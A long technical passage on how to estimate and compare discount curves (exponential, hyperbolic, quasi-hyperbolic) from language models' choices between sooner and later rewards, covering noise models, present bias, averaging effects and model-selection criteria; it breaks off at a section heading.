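Goli and Singh call this a lexicographic preference, meaning that the model compares the dates first and considers the amounts only if the dates are the same. To check, they offered two amounts on the same date. GPT-3.5 chose the larger amount in 74% of its answers, so it could tell the amounts apart. But it chose the smaller amount for no benefit about a quarter of the time, which suggests that many of its answers did not come from comparing the options.

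A fitting program can still return a rate for such a model, but the estimate is unstable because ln(1 + δ) is the effect of waiting divided by the effect of money, which is close to zero. Suppose an extra year divides the odds of waiting by 1.5. If doubling the reward multiplies the odds by 1.01, the fitted δ is nearly 2 trillion. If it multiplies them by 0.99, δ is almost −1, as if rewards became enormously more valuable with delay. Sampling error alone could move the estimate from one to the other. Goli and Singh therefore estimated rates only for GPT-4.

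### Fitting a different curve

The same method works with any discount function. The log odds become

(1/μ)·[ln(x_L/x_S) + ln D(t_L) − ln D(t_S)].

For the hyperbola, the last two terms add up to ln[(1 + kt_S)/(1 + kt_L)]. Suppose a chooser needs 2.8 times as much to wait from month 1 to month 13. The hyperbola then has k = 0.176 per month, and the two curves need these ratios:

| Extra wait after month 1 | Exponential (δ = 1.8) | Hyperbola (k = 0.176) |
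|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.09 | 1.15 |
| 3 months | 1.29 | 1.45 |
| 12 months | 2.80 | 2.80 |
| 36 months | 21.95 | 6.40 |

The longest wait separates the curves best. One of Goli and Singh's offers was 8,000 tokens after an extra 36 months. With μ = 0.5, the exponential chooser accepts it 12% of the time and the hyperbolic chooser 61%. If a model accepts it in six of ten answers, the log-likelihood (the sum of the logs of the probabilities of the recorded answers) is −13.4 for the exponential and −6.7 for the hyperbola, so these answers are about 750 times more probable under the hyperbola. If the model accepts only once in ten, its answers are about 300 times more probable under the exponential.

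A full comparison finds the best μ and the best δ or k for each curve, then adds up the log-likelihood over all the questions. Each curve has two parameters, so the one with the higher likelihood fits better. A curve with a third parameter would need a penalty for its extra flexibility.

These questions can't distinguish the quasi-hyperbolic curve from the exponential. Both payments are always delayed, so β cancels and the two curves have the same likelihood. Goli and Singh chose the one-month delay to keep present bias out of the estimates. They report only the exponential fit, but they supplied replication files with the journal article, so others could fit the hyperbola to the same answers.

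### What the noise is assumed to affect

A likelihood also depends on how the formula treats mistakes. Goli and Singh's formula uses the ratio of the two discounted values. A common alternative uses the difference:

P(later) = 1/(1 + exp(−λ(V_L − V_S))),

where λ measures precision. Take δ = 1.8 and compare $10 now or $30 in a year with $100 now or $300 in a year. The ratio formula predicts the same share of waiting for both. With λ = 0.1 per dollar, the difference formula predicts 52% for the small sums and 67% for the large ones. Repeating the questions with larger and smaller sums would show which formula describes a model better, but Goli and Singh always set the sooner payment at 1,000 tokens.

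Using differences in discounted value causes another problem when both payments are in the future. A chooser with an extremely high discount rate values both at almost nothing, so the difference between them is tiny and the predicted probability of choosing either one approaches one half. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, prove that with exponential, hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic curves, greater impatience beyond some point raises the predicted probability of choosing the later payment.

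In one of their examples, a person receives $15,000 a year and can have the payment raised to $20,000 in year 5 or to $21,000 in year 10. The predicted probability of choosing year 10 starts to rise once the annual discount rate passes 19%. They expect the problem to matter less in ordinary experiments, where the payments are closer together.

Language-model studies often use long delays, and the models can discount steeply. For Goli and Singh's offer of 1,157 tokens after an extra 36 months, the difference formula wrongly makes the log odds of choosing the later reward rise with δ once δ passes 2.5, which is not far above GPT-4's estimates. Under the ratio formula, the log odds keep falling as δ rises.

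Apesteguia and Ballester's own solution puts the noise in the discount rate. In their model, the chooser draws a rate at random for each choice and follows it exactly. The probability of waiting is then the probability of drawing a rate low enough to make waiting worthwhile. *Random Discounted Expected Utility*, by Apesteguia, Ballester and Gutiérrez-Daza, extends the idea to risk and time preferences together.

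Goli and Singh's questions could show whether a model's discount rate varies between draws or stays fixed while its choices are noisy. When offered 100% interest, a model whose rate varies and falls below 100% on 30% of draws will wait 30% of the time, whether the extra wait is one month or 36. A model with a fixed rate of 180% and a μ of 0.5 will wait 49% of the time for the one-month gap and 12% for the 36-month gap.

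A fixed rate is the more natural assumption for a one-letter answer, because the token scores are the same each time the model receives the same prompt and only the sampled letter changes. A varying rate makes more sense if the model reasons first, since each run can produce different arguments for and against waiting. It also makes sense for data pooled across languages, because if a single δ is fitted to ten languages, any real differences between them are absorbed into μ.

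In human data, the choice between these models made little difference to the estimated discount rate. Apesteguia and Ballester used data from an earlier experiment with 253 people and estimated an annual rate of 27% when they treated values as noisy and 26% when they let the rate vary. The models may not agree as closely when rates are near 200%.

The formula needs a separate parameter for occasional lapses. Suppose μ = 0.1 and δ = 1.8, and the language model once chooses to wait an extra 36 months at 5% interest. The formula gives this answer a probability of about 2 in 10 trillion, so this one lapse lowers the log-likelihood by 29 and can change the estimates a lot. If the formula allows a random answer 2% of the time, the same lapse lowers it by only 4.6.

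Abels and colleagues' October 2026 model of cooperation games includes lapses, decision precision and a tendency to repeat the previous action. They also estimate the probability that the language model looks only one step ahead. This lets them represent a language model that ignores the future in some decisions and considers it in others, which a single discount factor can't do.

### When the answers never vary

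At temperature zero, a model usually gives the same answer each time. Rios-Sialer and colleagues describe choice without an error term, so the model always takes the option with the higher discounted value.

Suppose a model always takes the 1,000 tokens at interest rates up to 100% and always waits at 200%. As μ approaches zero, any δ between 1 and 2 fits equally well, just as with a clean switch at a single delay. A fitting program may still report a single value from that range.

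Asking the same questions again doesn't narrow the range, and it can create false precision when the curve fits imperfectly. If a researcher enters 100 identical answers to each question as independent observations, the standard errors shrink by a factor of ten, although the repeats contain no new information.

*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) fits a logit to choices made at temperature zero. It interprets the error term as unexplained variation between questions, not as randomness in repeated answers. This is reasonable, but it changes what μ means. A high μ now shows that the formula fits the model's answers poorly, even if those answers never change when the questions are repeated.

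Fixed answers can still rule out a curve. Suppose a model refuses 2,000 tokens for waiting an extra 12 months but accepts 8,000 for waiting an extra 36. On the exponential curve, the refusal requires δ above 1 and the acceptance requires δ below 1, so no rate fits both. A hyperbolic curve with k = 0.176 predicts both answers.

### Using token scores as the data

If researchers can see the scores behind an answer, they can measure how strongly the model favours an option that it always chooses. In their 2026 study of risk, Buchanan and Foster do this for seven open models. They regress the gap between the scores for answers A and B on the differences in return and risk between the two investments. The ratio of the two effects gives the model's risk aversion. This takes only one pass through the model per question, and temperature doesn't affect the estimate.

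For time preferences, a researcher could regress the later option's score minus the sooner option's score on ln(x_L/x_S) and the extra wait in years. If the coefficients are a and −b, the annual discount rate is δ = exp(b/a) − 1. This is Goli and Singh's regression with the log odds measured directly.

Buchanan and Foster also checked that their method can recover a known value. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow a risk aversion of 0.0045, and the estimate on new questions was 0.00456. A similar test for discounting would train one model on an exponential curve and another on a hyperbola, then check whether the correct curve fits each model's choices best.

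The method measures the scores precisely, but the scores depend on more than the options' returns and risks. Buchanan and Foster's 12 models, which include GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 4 31B, ranked investments consistently but failed when something irrelevant changed:

- **Identical options.** When A and B were the same investment, most models strongly favoured one label. Qwen3-14B scored 0.001 on an index where 1 means an even split, which corresponds to choosing the same label more than 99.9% of the time.
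- **A useless third option.** Adding an investment worse than both of the others should leave the odds between those two unchanged. Gemma 4 scored 0.122 on a similar index, which corresponds to the odds changing by a factor of about 15. Llama 3.1 8B did best, at 0.920.
- **Different wording.** Llama 3.1 8B's estimated risk aversion fell from 0.0091 to 0.00015 when the same options appeared in a compact layout. The standard errors were 0.0004 and 0.0001, so they gave no hint of a 60-fold change. Gemma 4's estimate moved only between 0.0044 and 0.0050.

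A choice that a model makes 99% of the time carries about a twenty-fifth as much information as one it makes 50% of the time, so the most useful questions are those where the model is nearly indifferent. These are also the questions where an option's position affects the choice most. In the seven open models, position alone determined 42% of choices between equally valued investments and none when one investment was clearly better.

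Reasoning did not solve this problem. In the four models that Buchanan and Foster tested with reasoning, it made choices more decisive but also increased the effect of position. These experiments involve risk, so they don't show how large the same failures would be for choices about money and delay. They do show that an estimate with a narrow confidence interval for one version of a prompt can give no information about choices under another version.

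### Discount factors from job offers

*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve working paper, estimates patience from a job-search problem instead of choices between a sooner and a later payment. Each day, an unemployed worker receives a benefit b and a job offer at a random wage. The worker can accept the offer and earn that wage permanently, or refuse it, collect the benefit and see another offer the next day. A more patient worker holds out for a higher wage.

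One method first estimates the lowest wage that the language model accepts, called the switch point. Its likelihood function uses one probability of accepting below the switch point and another above it, which allows for stray answers. The method rejects the switch point if a single acceptance probability fits the answers better after a penalty for complexity. It then calculates the discount factor that would make it optimal to switch at this wage.

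The calculation assumes exponential discounting, which multiplies a reward t days away by β^t. Here β is the daily discount factor and does not measure present bias. Because of this assumption, the estimates are not evidence that an exponential curve fits the choices better than a hyperbolic one.

The average β was between about 0.2 and 0.8 for open models such as Gemma 3, Phi 4 and Mistral Small. Estimates varied widely for the same model and prompt, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.3. Some answers fitted no β, often because the model accepted wages below its benefit. Describing the problem as a job search instead of the sale of a financial asset raised β by 0.46 for Mistral Small 3.1 and lowered it by 0.52 for OLMo 2.

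Even a β of 0.8 per day is hard to believe as a time preference, because it makes $100 in ten days worth $11 now. The model was also told to maximize its lifetime income, so it had no reason to discount beyond the stated chance of dying. A low β may therefore mean that the model failed to work out the best strategy.

A simple rule of thumb could produce such estimates. Suppose the benefit is $150 and the wage offers have a mean of $200 and a standard deviation of $50. Leaving aside the chance of dying, the lowest acceptable wage w satisfies

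w = b + [β/(1 − β)]·E[max(offer − w, 0)].

A model that accepts any above-average offer has w = 200, which gives a β of 0.71. Even to match the steep annual rate of 180% from the GPT-4 example, the model would have to refuse every offer below about $300, which is two standard deviations above the mean.

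## Can present bias and long-run discounting be estimated separately?

Researchers can estimate present bias (β) and long-run discounting (δ) separately, but a single choice between money now and money later shows only their combined effect. *Artificial Finance*, which estimated both parameters for seven language models in 2025, used the minimum number of questions needed to separate them. Some of its conclusions contradict its table of answers.

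### What each choice reveals

Suppose a chooser is indifferent between x now and y after t periods. On the quasi-hyperbolic curve, y is worth βδ^t·y today, so

x/y = βδ^t.

If x also arrives in the future, after s periods, β cancels, as it did in the 20-cent price list:

βδ^s·x = βδ^t·y, so x/y = δ^(t−s).

A choice between money now and money in t months depends on βδ^t, while a choice between two delayed amounts depends on δ alone. For example, if a chooser is indifferent between $100 now and $200 in 12 months, then βδ^12 = 0.5. With δ measured per month, that fits β = 1 and δ = 0.944, β = 0.7 and δ = 0.972, or β = 0.5 and δ = 1. If the same chooser is also indifferent between $100 in 12 months and $140 in 24 months, then δ^12 = 1/1.4 = 0.714, so δ = 0.972 and β = 0.5/0.714 = 0.7.

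A second delay from today also works. In terms of the indifference multiplier M, the first equation becomes

ln M(t) = −ln β − t·ln δ.

On a graph of ln M against the delay, a quasi-hyperbolic chooser's answers lie on a straight line with slope −ln δ and vertical intercept −ln β. The line passes through the origin if β is 1, above it if the chooser is present-biased, and below it if β is greater than 1.

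Two points determine a line, so any two positive answers produce a β and a δ, with no data left to test whether the quasi-hyperbolic curve was the right one. Suppose a hyperbolic chooser has k = 1 per year and so would need $200 in one year or $1,100 in ten years to give up $100 now. For this chooser, value doesn't drop suddenly after the present, since $100 tomorrow is worth $99.73 today. Yet the equations give δ = 0.827 per year and β = 0.604, which looks like severe present bias. Questions about one and two months would have given the same chooser a β of 0.994.

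A third delay would show the problem. For a payment in five years, the fitted quasi-hyperbolic curve predicts $427, but the hyperbolic chooser asks for $600.

The four delays in *EconEvals* are enough to test the form of the discount curve, but its one-month grid stops at $105. A chooser with β below 0.952 would refuse every one-month offer, so its indifference point at that delay would be censored. The pooled human estimate of β for money, 0.938, is below this cutoff. Extending the grid to $150 would fix this.

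### Seven models and two sums of money

Orhan Erdem and Ragavi Ashok put 14 questions from an international survey to models including GPT-4o, o1, o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek R1, all since replaced by newer models. In two of the questions, the model had to give the amount X in one year and the amount Y in ten years that would each be as attractive as $100 now. The researchers asked for the model's own preference and told it that no calculation was needed.

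Each model answered the full set in 100 separate sessions at temperature 0.7, and Erdem and Ashok took its median answer to each question. Their formulas are the two equations above, solved for the parameters:

δ = (X/Y)^(1/9) and β = 100/(δX).

The table of results summarises the seven models' medians:

| | Lowest | Median | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum in one year (X) | $100 | $105 | $110 | $103.60 |
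| Sum in ten years (Y) | $150 | $259 | $310 | $231.10 |

With X = 105 and Y = 259, δ is (105/259)^(1/9) = 0.905 and β is 100/(0.905 × 105) = 1.053. A β above 1 indicates future bias. This chooser requires a 5% return for the first year of waiting and 10.6% a year for the next nine, whereas a present-biased chooser requires the highest annual return for the first year.

However, these medians may come from different models. Suppose one model answers $105 and $163, which matches 5% compound interest, and another answers $110 and $259, which matches 10%. Both models have a β of exactly 1, but combining the first model's $105 with the second's $259 would show a future bias that neither model has.

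Survey respondents gave very different answers. Across 53 countries and the seven models together, the median sums were $200 and $1,000, and the formulas then give δ = 0.836 and β = 0.598. Those sums are close to the hyperbolic chooser's $200 and $1,100 above, so the low β could result from fitting the wrong curve.

### Did four models really have a δ above 1?

*Artificial Finance* reports a δ above 1 for four models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek), but the median answers in its own table cannot produce one. δ exceeds 1 only if a model's ten-year sum is smaller than its one-year sum, and the lowest ten-year sum is $150 while the highest one-year sum is $110. Even a model with both of those answers would have a δ of (110/150)^(1/9) = 0.966.

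Inverting the formula by mistake would not explain the claim either, because it would give all seven models a δ above 1, not just four. Erdem and Ashok may have calculated δ for each session and then taken the median. In that case, each of the four models must have given a smaller amount for the ten-year delay than for the one-year delay in at least half of its sessions, while its median ten-year answer stayed at $150 or more. This is arithmetically possible but very unlikely to happen with four models. No known later version of the paper resolves the conflict, so the four-model result should not count as evidence that language models value money more the longer they wait for it.

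The paper reports a β of 1.13 for Gemini and says that the other models' values make sense, meaning that they lie between 0 and 1. Gemini's figure is consistent with the table if it answered $100 for one year and about $300 for ten, but it can't have been the only model with a β above 1. The seven one-year answers have a minimum of $100, a median of $105, a maximum of $110 and a mean of $103.60, so three must be about $100, three about $105 and one $110. A model that answers $100 for one year and at least $150 for ten has a β of at least 1.04, so at least three models were future-biased (β above 1) on this formula.

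Calling these answers future-biased may overinterpret them. If a model's answer for a one-year delay is exactly $100, it may not be discounting, or it may be repeating the number in the question. The formula can't represent either case, so both appear as future bias.

A third survey question is a better test of coherence. It offered $3,400 this month or $3,800 next month, about a month's wait for 12% more. Every model's median one-year answer was $110 or less, so all seven should have chosen to wait. The table shows that they split five to two, so at least two models typically refused 12% for a month despite accepting 10% or less for a year. If value is proportional to money, no discount function that falls with delay can produce this pattern. The magnitude effect would not explain it either, because it would make the models more willing to wait for these larger sums.

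Only fairly modest conclusions hold up. The models' answers implied little or no premium for waiting one year and a considerably larger one for waiting ten. They also showed more patience than most of the national samples. Except for Gemini, it is unclear which β and δ each model had.

### Why the product is easier to estimate

Even with a sound design and the right curve, β and δ are harder to estimate separately than their product, βδ. Suppose the true values are β = 0.8 and δ = 0.5 per period. The chooser is then indifferent between $100 now, $250 after one period and $500 after two. If the researcher measures the $500 sum 5% too high, at $525, the estimate of δ falls to 0.476 and the estimate of β rises to 0.84, but their product stays at 0.40.

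Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, found the same pattern in a more complicated setting, where people make a series of choices and correctly foresee their own future present bias. Data on two periods identify only the product βδ. Data on three periods identify both parameters in principle, and the method recovered β = 0.80 and δ = 0.50 from the exact choice probabilities.

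They then drew 100 simulated data sets of a million people each. The separate estimates of β and δ spread out along the curve β = 0.40/δ, while their product varied much less. An ordinary exponential model fitted to data from the same chooser gave a discount factor of 0.40. This estimate of δ included the present bias, but nothing in the fit showed that anything was wrong.

In their model, β and δ are hard to separate because they enter the equations almost interchangeably. This is less of a problem with price lists because the researcher chooses the dates. If each indifference point has an independent error of 5%, questions at one and two months give an error of about 11% in β. Questions at one and ten months reduce it to under 6%. But with a wider gap, the estimate depends more on δ being constant between the two dates, as the hyperbolic chooser with a false β of 0.604 shows. Abbring and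 colleagues recommend designing studies around preference reversals instead.

### Paired lists with a front-end delay

The paired price lists that Toubia and colleagues used with people can separate present bias (β) from long-run discounting (δ). For a gap of g between payments, the list with an immediate payment gives βδ^g and the list with a front-end delay gives δ^g, so dividing the first by the second gives β. Andreoni and Sprenger included a similar pair with a 35-day gap, one list starting on the day of the experiment and the other 35 days later.

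Unlike asking about one and ten years, this method estimates β without extending δ to a different length of wait. It still assumes that the curve is quasi-hyperbolic, but additional front-end delays can test this. The table shows the sum two choosers each want for waiting 12 months longer instead of taking $100. Both want $200 if the $100 is immediate. The apparent β is the sum they want when the $100 is delayed, divided by $200.

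| Front-end delay | Hyperbolic chooser (k = 1 per year) | Apparent β | Quasi-hyperbolic chooser (β = 0.7) | Apparent β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $192 | 0.96 | $140 | 0.70 |
| 12 months | $150 | 0.75 | $140 | 0.70 |
| 60 months | $117 | 0.58 | $140 | 0.70 |

The quasi-hyperbolic curve is a reasonable description if the apparent β stays the same at every front-end delay. If β keeps falling, as in the third column, there is no single β to report. One pair of lists gives only one row of this table, which is not enough to distinguish the two choosers.

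Estimating β from the lists also assumes that value is proportional to money. If value instead follows the square-root rule, a true β of 0.9 would appear as 0.81. This curvature can exaggerate present bias but can't create it, because a true β of 1 would still appear as 1.

### Dividing money between two dates

Convex time budgets let researchers estimate curvature along with β and δ. Instead of choosing one payment, the respondent divides a sum between two dates, and money left for the later date earns interest. Andreoni and Sprenger gave each of 97 students 45 of these budgets, with 100 tokens to divide in each. A token was usually worth 20 cents on the later date and between 10 and 20 cents on the sooner one. The sooner date was the day of the experiment, a week later or 35 days later, and the gap between the two dates was 35, 70 or 98 days.

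Let c_S and c_L be the amounts that the respondent takes on the sooner and later dates. If the value of an amount c is c^α, with α below 1, and the respondent has no other money to consider, the best division satisfies

ln(c_S/c_L) = [ln β·N + g·ln δ + ln(1 + i)]/(α − 1),

where g is the gap, i is the interest earned over it, and N is 1 if the sooner date is today and 0 otherwise. The response to interest identifies α. Given α, the response to the length of the gap identifies δ, and any extra money taken when the sooner date is today identifies β.

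For example, let α = 0.9, δ^g = 0.9 and i = 25%, so that a token is worth 16 cents sooner or 20 cents later. When both dates are in the future, the respondent allocates 28 tokens to the sooner date. If the sooner date is today, a respondent with β = 1 again allocates 28, while one with β = 0.9 allocates 52. A small present bias therefore shifts many tokens to the sooner date, and a single allocation is more informative than a choice between A and B.

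The method loses this advantage if respondents put all the money on one date, as the formula predicts they will when value is proportional to money. Thirty-six of the 97 students did so in all 45 budgets, so their answers carry little more information than binary choices.

Language models could fail in the opposite way. A model that always splits the tokens 50:50, regardless of the dates or the interest rate, has c_S/c_L = 1/(1 + i). The regression returns α = 0, β = 1 and δ = 1, which describes a perfectly patient chooser with no present bias and a strong wish to spread money out. A researcher should check the raw allocations before trusting such an estimate.

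### How large a present bias should the design detect?

Human studies disagree about present bias for money. Andreoni and Sprenger estimated β at 1.004, with a standard error of 0.002. They took care to make sooner and later payments equally convenient and reliable, for example by delivering both to the students' own mailboxes. They acknowledge that even their same-day payments arrived hours after the decision, which may have been long enough to remove the bias.

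*Present bias for monetary and dietary rewards* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2022) also used convex budgets and reached the opposite result. Its 697 participants, all Chinese high-school students, chose between the same two dates twice, first a week before the sooner date and then on that date. The estimated β was 0.65 for money, 0.69 for healthy food and 0.71 for unhealthy food.

One explanation for the studies that find no present bias is that people can borrow and save outside the experiment, so they should choose the later payment whenever its return beats the market interest rate, however they feel about waiting. If so, present bias should appear for food but not for money, yet Cheung and colleagues found it for both.

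Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets*, examined 220 estimates from 28 articles and found present bias on average, with large differences between studies. The more recent *A Meta-Analysis of Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* reports a pooled estimate of 0.938 after correcting for selective reporting (95% confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972).

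Distinguishing a β of 0.938 from 1 at the 5% level with one pair of lists requires a standard error of about 2.3% on each indifference point. The earlier example, with 20 answers at each of five amounts, had a standard error of about 10%. Reducing it to 2.3% by repetition alone would take about 19 times as many answers, though a finer grid around the indifference point would help.

No known study reports both β and δ for a language model released in 2026. Abels and colleagues use both symbols in their October 2026 model, but their β stands for decision precision, not present bias. *Sparks of Rationality* comes closest to a suitable design, because the sooner payment is immediate in some choices and delayed in others, but it does not estimate β or δ.

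## How do delay range, averaging and the scoring rule decide which curve wins?

Researchers comparing discount curves choose which delays to ask about, how large a sum to offer, whether to pool prompts and how to measure error. Any of these choices can change which curve fits best, though they have little to do with the language model itself.

### Short delays can't separate the curves

Suppose a chooser is exactly hyperbolic with k = 0.01 per month, so that $1,000 in a year is worth $893 now. An exponential through the same 12-month value has r = ln(1.12)/12, or 0.0094 per month. The two curves stay very close for the first two years:

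| Delay | Hyperbola | Exponential | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.9901 | 0.9906 | 0.0005 |
| 6 months | 0.9434 | 0.9449 | 0.0015 |
| 12 months | 0.8929 | 0.8929 | 0 |
| 24 months | 0.8065 | 0.7972 | 0.0093 |
| 60 months | 0.6250 | 0.5674 | 0.0576 |
| 120 months | 0.4545 | 0.3220 | 0.1326 |

In an earlier example, 100 answers at one delay gave an indifference multiplier with a standard error of about 10%. At six months, the multipliers on these two curves differ by 0.16%. A researcher would need about 1.5 million answers to make that gap twice the standard error, even if they knew the 12-month value exactly. At 60 months the gap is about 10%, so about 430 answers would be enough, and at 120 months fewer than 100 would be.

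Whether a delay is too short depends on the chooser's k, because the hyperbola's shape depends only on k × t. A chooser with k = 0.1 per month shows the same gaps as one with k = 0.01, but at a tenth of the delays. The range should extend beyond 1/k, the delay at which a hyperbolic chooser values a reward at half its amount, which is 100 months for k = 0.01 and 10 months for k = 0.1. A small pilot can give a rough estimate of k before the researcher fixes the delays.

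### A capped grid flattens the tail

Longer delays create a different problem, because a steep discounter's indifference point soon exceeds the largest sum on offer. Suppose a chooser is exactly exponential with r = 0.1 per month, and the researcher offers at most ten times the immediate sum. If the researcher records every refusal of that largest sum as a multiplier of 10, the answers look like this:

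| Delay | True M | Recorded M | Recorded 1/M | Best exponential | Best hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3.3 | 3.3 | 0.301 | 0.316 | 0.301 |
| 24 months | 11.0 | 10 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.177 |
| 36 months | 36.6 | 10 | 0.100 | 0.032 | 0.126 |
| 48 months | 121.5 | 10 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.097 |
| 60 months | 403.4 | 10 | 0.100 | 0.003 | 0.079 |
| Mean absolute error | | | | 0.054 | 0.025 |

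The cap stops the recorded curve from falling below 0.1. A hyperbola falls slowly at long delays, so it fits this artificial tail better, with less than half the exponential's error.

The researcher can avoid this by counting an error at a capped point only when a curve predicts a multiplier M below the cap. A prediction of 400 is consistent with a refusal at 10, so it should count as no error. The exponential with r = 0.1 then fits perfectly, while the best hyperbola has an error of 0.019. Fitting the choices by maximum likelihood solves the problem in the same way, since anyone with a multiplier above 10 would probably refuse at 10.

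Raising the cap also helps. With a cap of 20, the exponential has the smaller error (0.022 against 0.031) even if the researcher treats the capped points as exact.

### Averaging exponentials can produce a hyperbola

A model may discount exponentially under every wording, persona and language, but at rates that differ between them. The average of its discount curves then won't be exponential, and can be exactly hyperbolic.

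Suppose the rates follow an exponential distribution with mean k. (This describes how often each rate occurs and has nothing to do with exponential discounting.) A rate of r then has density (1/k)·exp(−r/k), and the average discount function is

∫₀^∞ exp(−rt)·(1/k)·exp(−r/k) dr = (1/k)/(t + 1/k) = 1/(1 + kt).

Every condition's curve contributes to the average at short delays, but the steep curves fall to almost nothing at long delays. The average then depends mainly on the shallow curves, so it falls more slowly.

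Other distributions of rates give related curves. In *Why wait?*, Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) average exponential curves over a gamma distribution of rates with mean k and shape n, and get (1 + kt/n)^(−n). When n = 1, this is the ordinary hyperbola. The standard deviation of the rates is k/√n, which equals the mean when n = 1 and half the mean when n = 4, so as n rises the rates cluster more tightly around k and the average approaches an exponential.

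Researchers originally used this derivation for a single chooser, not a pooled sample. *Microfoundations of Discounting* (2019) credits Sozou (1998) with applying it to someone who doesn't know how likely a delayed reward is to disappear before it arrives. The algebra is the same when the uncertainty is about which prompt the researcher used.

The rates don't need to follow any special distribution for the hyperbola to fit better. Suppose a model is exponential under three personas, with rates of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.2 per month:

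| Delay | r = 0.01 | r = 0.05 | r = 0.2 | Average | Best hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.990 | 0.951 | 0.819 | 0.920 | 0.926 |
| 6 months | 0.942 | 0.741 | 0.301 | 0.661 | 0.674 |
| 12 months | 0.887 | 0.549 | 0.091 | 0.509 | 0.509 |
| 24 months | 0.787 | 0.301 | 0.008 | 0.365 | 0.341 |
| 60 months | 0.549 | 0.050 | 0.000 | 0.200 | 0.172 |

The hyperbola fits the average with an error of 0.014, compared with 0.070 for the best exponential. A researcher who saw only the average would conclude that the model discounts hyperbolically, although it does not under any persona.

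This result depends on averaging the values of D(t). At 24 months, the same three personas give very different pooled values under other methods:

- The average of the three values of D is 0.365.
- The median is 0.301, which is the curve with r = 0.05.
- The geometric mean is 0.125, which is an exponential with the average rate, 0.087.
- Averaging the three multipliers and then inverting gives 0.024.

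The median and the geometric mean both preserve the exponential form. Averaging the multipliers distorts it, so that the discount rate seems to rise with delay.

If we pool choices across prompts and find the amount at which the model chooses to wait half the time, we get the median multiplier, provided the model switches cleanly under each prompt. The area-equivalent multiplier that Mráz and Shenk used averages ln M across sums of different sizes, so it gives a geometric mean. Neither method should make exponential curves look hyperbolic when combined, unless some multipliers exceed the cap.

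Averaging hyperbolas also makes k depend on the delay. *Hyperbolic Discounting of the Far-Distant Future* (2017) proves that an average of hyperbolas approaches, at very long delays, a hyperbola whose k is the harmonic mean of the individual values. If a model has a k of 0.02 per month under one wording and 0.2 under another, the k implied by the averaged curve falls from 0.103 at one month to 0.042 at ten years, and eventually approaches 0.036. Two studies of the same model could therefore report different values of k because they used different delays.

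### Curved utility changes the hyperbola's form

Experimenters often assume that value is proportional to money, as *Individual Differences in Intertemporal Choice* notes. Suppose instead that x dollars have a value of x^α, with α below 1. At indifference, the immediate sum x and the later sum Mx satisfy

x^α = D(t)·(Mx)^α, so 1/M(t) = D(t)^(1/α).

If D is exponential, 1/M is exp(−(r/α)t), so, as in the earlier square-root example, only the rate changes.

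If D is hyperbolic, 1/M is (1 + kt)^(−1/α). This curve has two parameters, and the ordinary one-parameter hyperbola matches it only if α = 1. With k = 0.05 per month and α = 0.5, for example, 1/M is 0.391 at 12 months and 0.063 at 60. If we fit both one-parameter curves to these values of 1/M at 1, 6, 12, 24 and 60 months, the hyperbola's error is 0.028 and the exponential's is 0.032. These errors are close enough that a little noise could make the exponential fit better, even though the chooser is exactly hyperbolic.

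Adding an exponent to the hyperbola fixes the fit but doesn't show why the exponent is needed. An exponent of 2 could come from square-root utility, or from pooling exponentials whose rates have a gamma distribution with n = 2. Fitting each prompt separately would reveal the pooling. Measuring the curvature of utility requires other questions, such as choices between risky payments or the divided budgets described earlier.

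### Errors on D(t) and errors on ln M(t)

The GPT-4o comparison scored each curve by its mean absolute error on 1/M(t). This score gives little weight to long delays. Predicting a value of 0.001 when the true value is 0.01 adds only 0.009 to the error, even though the predicted multiplier is 1,000 and the true one is 100.

Measuring the error on ln M(t) gives equal percentage errors in the multiplier equal weight. The error between multipliers of 1,000 and 100 is then 2.3 rather than 900. On this scale an exponential is a straight line through the origin, ln M = rt, while a hyperbola, ln M = ln(1 + kt), bends downwards.

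The right scale depends on the noise. If every multiplier has a standard error of 10%, the standard error of D is about 0.09 when D is 0.9, but only 0.005 when D is 0.05. Scoring D without weights gives most influence to the short delays, where the measurements are least precise and the curves are hardest to tell apart, so the logarithmic scale would be better for such data.

Scoring on ln M is also more sensitive to capped points. For the exponential chooser with r = 0.1 and a cap of 20, the exponential had the smaller error on D, but on ln M the same answers give it a mean error of 0.57, compared with 0.22 for the hyperbola. This happens because a multiplier of 403 recorded as 20 is a large error on a logarithmic scale. A researcher who uses ln M should therefore deal with the capped points first.

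### Penalties for flexibility

Mean absolute error makes no allowance for a curve's extra parameters. The usual alternatives start from L, the likelihood of the best-fitting version of a curve, and add a penalty:

- **Akaike information criterion (AIC):** −2 ln L + 2p, where p is the number of parameters.
- **Bayesian information criterion (BIC):** −2 ln L + p ln n, where n is the number of observations.
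- **Minimum description length (MDL):** −ln L + C, where C measures how many different data sets the curve could fit well.

A lower score is better on all of them. In cross-validation, the researcher instead fits the curve to part of the data, predicts the rest, and repeats this until every part has been the test set.

AIC and BIC penalize the exponential and the hyperbola equally, so they favor whichever fits better. MDL could penalize them differently. Under its standard approximation, with equal noise at delays of 1, 6, 12, 24 and 60 months, the exponential is slightly more flexible, but its penalty is only about 0.1 higher, which would matter only in a near tie.

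The penalty matters more for the quasi-hyperbolic curve, which has both β and δ. With 12 delays and a separate noise parameter, adding β lowers AIC only if it cuts the squared error by more than 15%, and lowers BIC only if it cuts it by more than 19%. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* uses a version of AIC corrected for small samples, which would require a 26% cut. With only five delays, the corrected version requires a 98% cut, so β would hardly ever be worth adding.

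*Discounting Behavior in Problem Gambling* compares the three curves by BIC and gives a common rule of thumb for the difference between two scores: below 2 is weak evidence, 2 to 6 is positive, 6 to 10 is strong and above 10 is very strong. For two curves with the same number of parameters, a difference of 10 means the data are about 150 times more probable under one than the other.

These labels assume independent observations. Counting a model's identical answers at temperature zero as separate observations inflates the difference in BIC and shrinks the standard errors of an estimated rate.

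### When the criteria disagree

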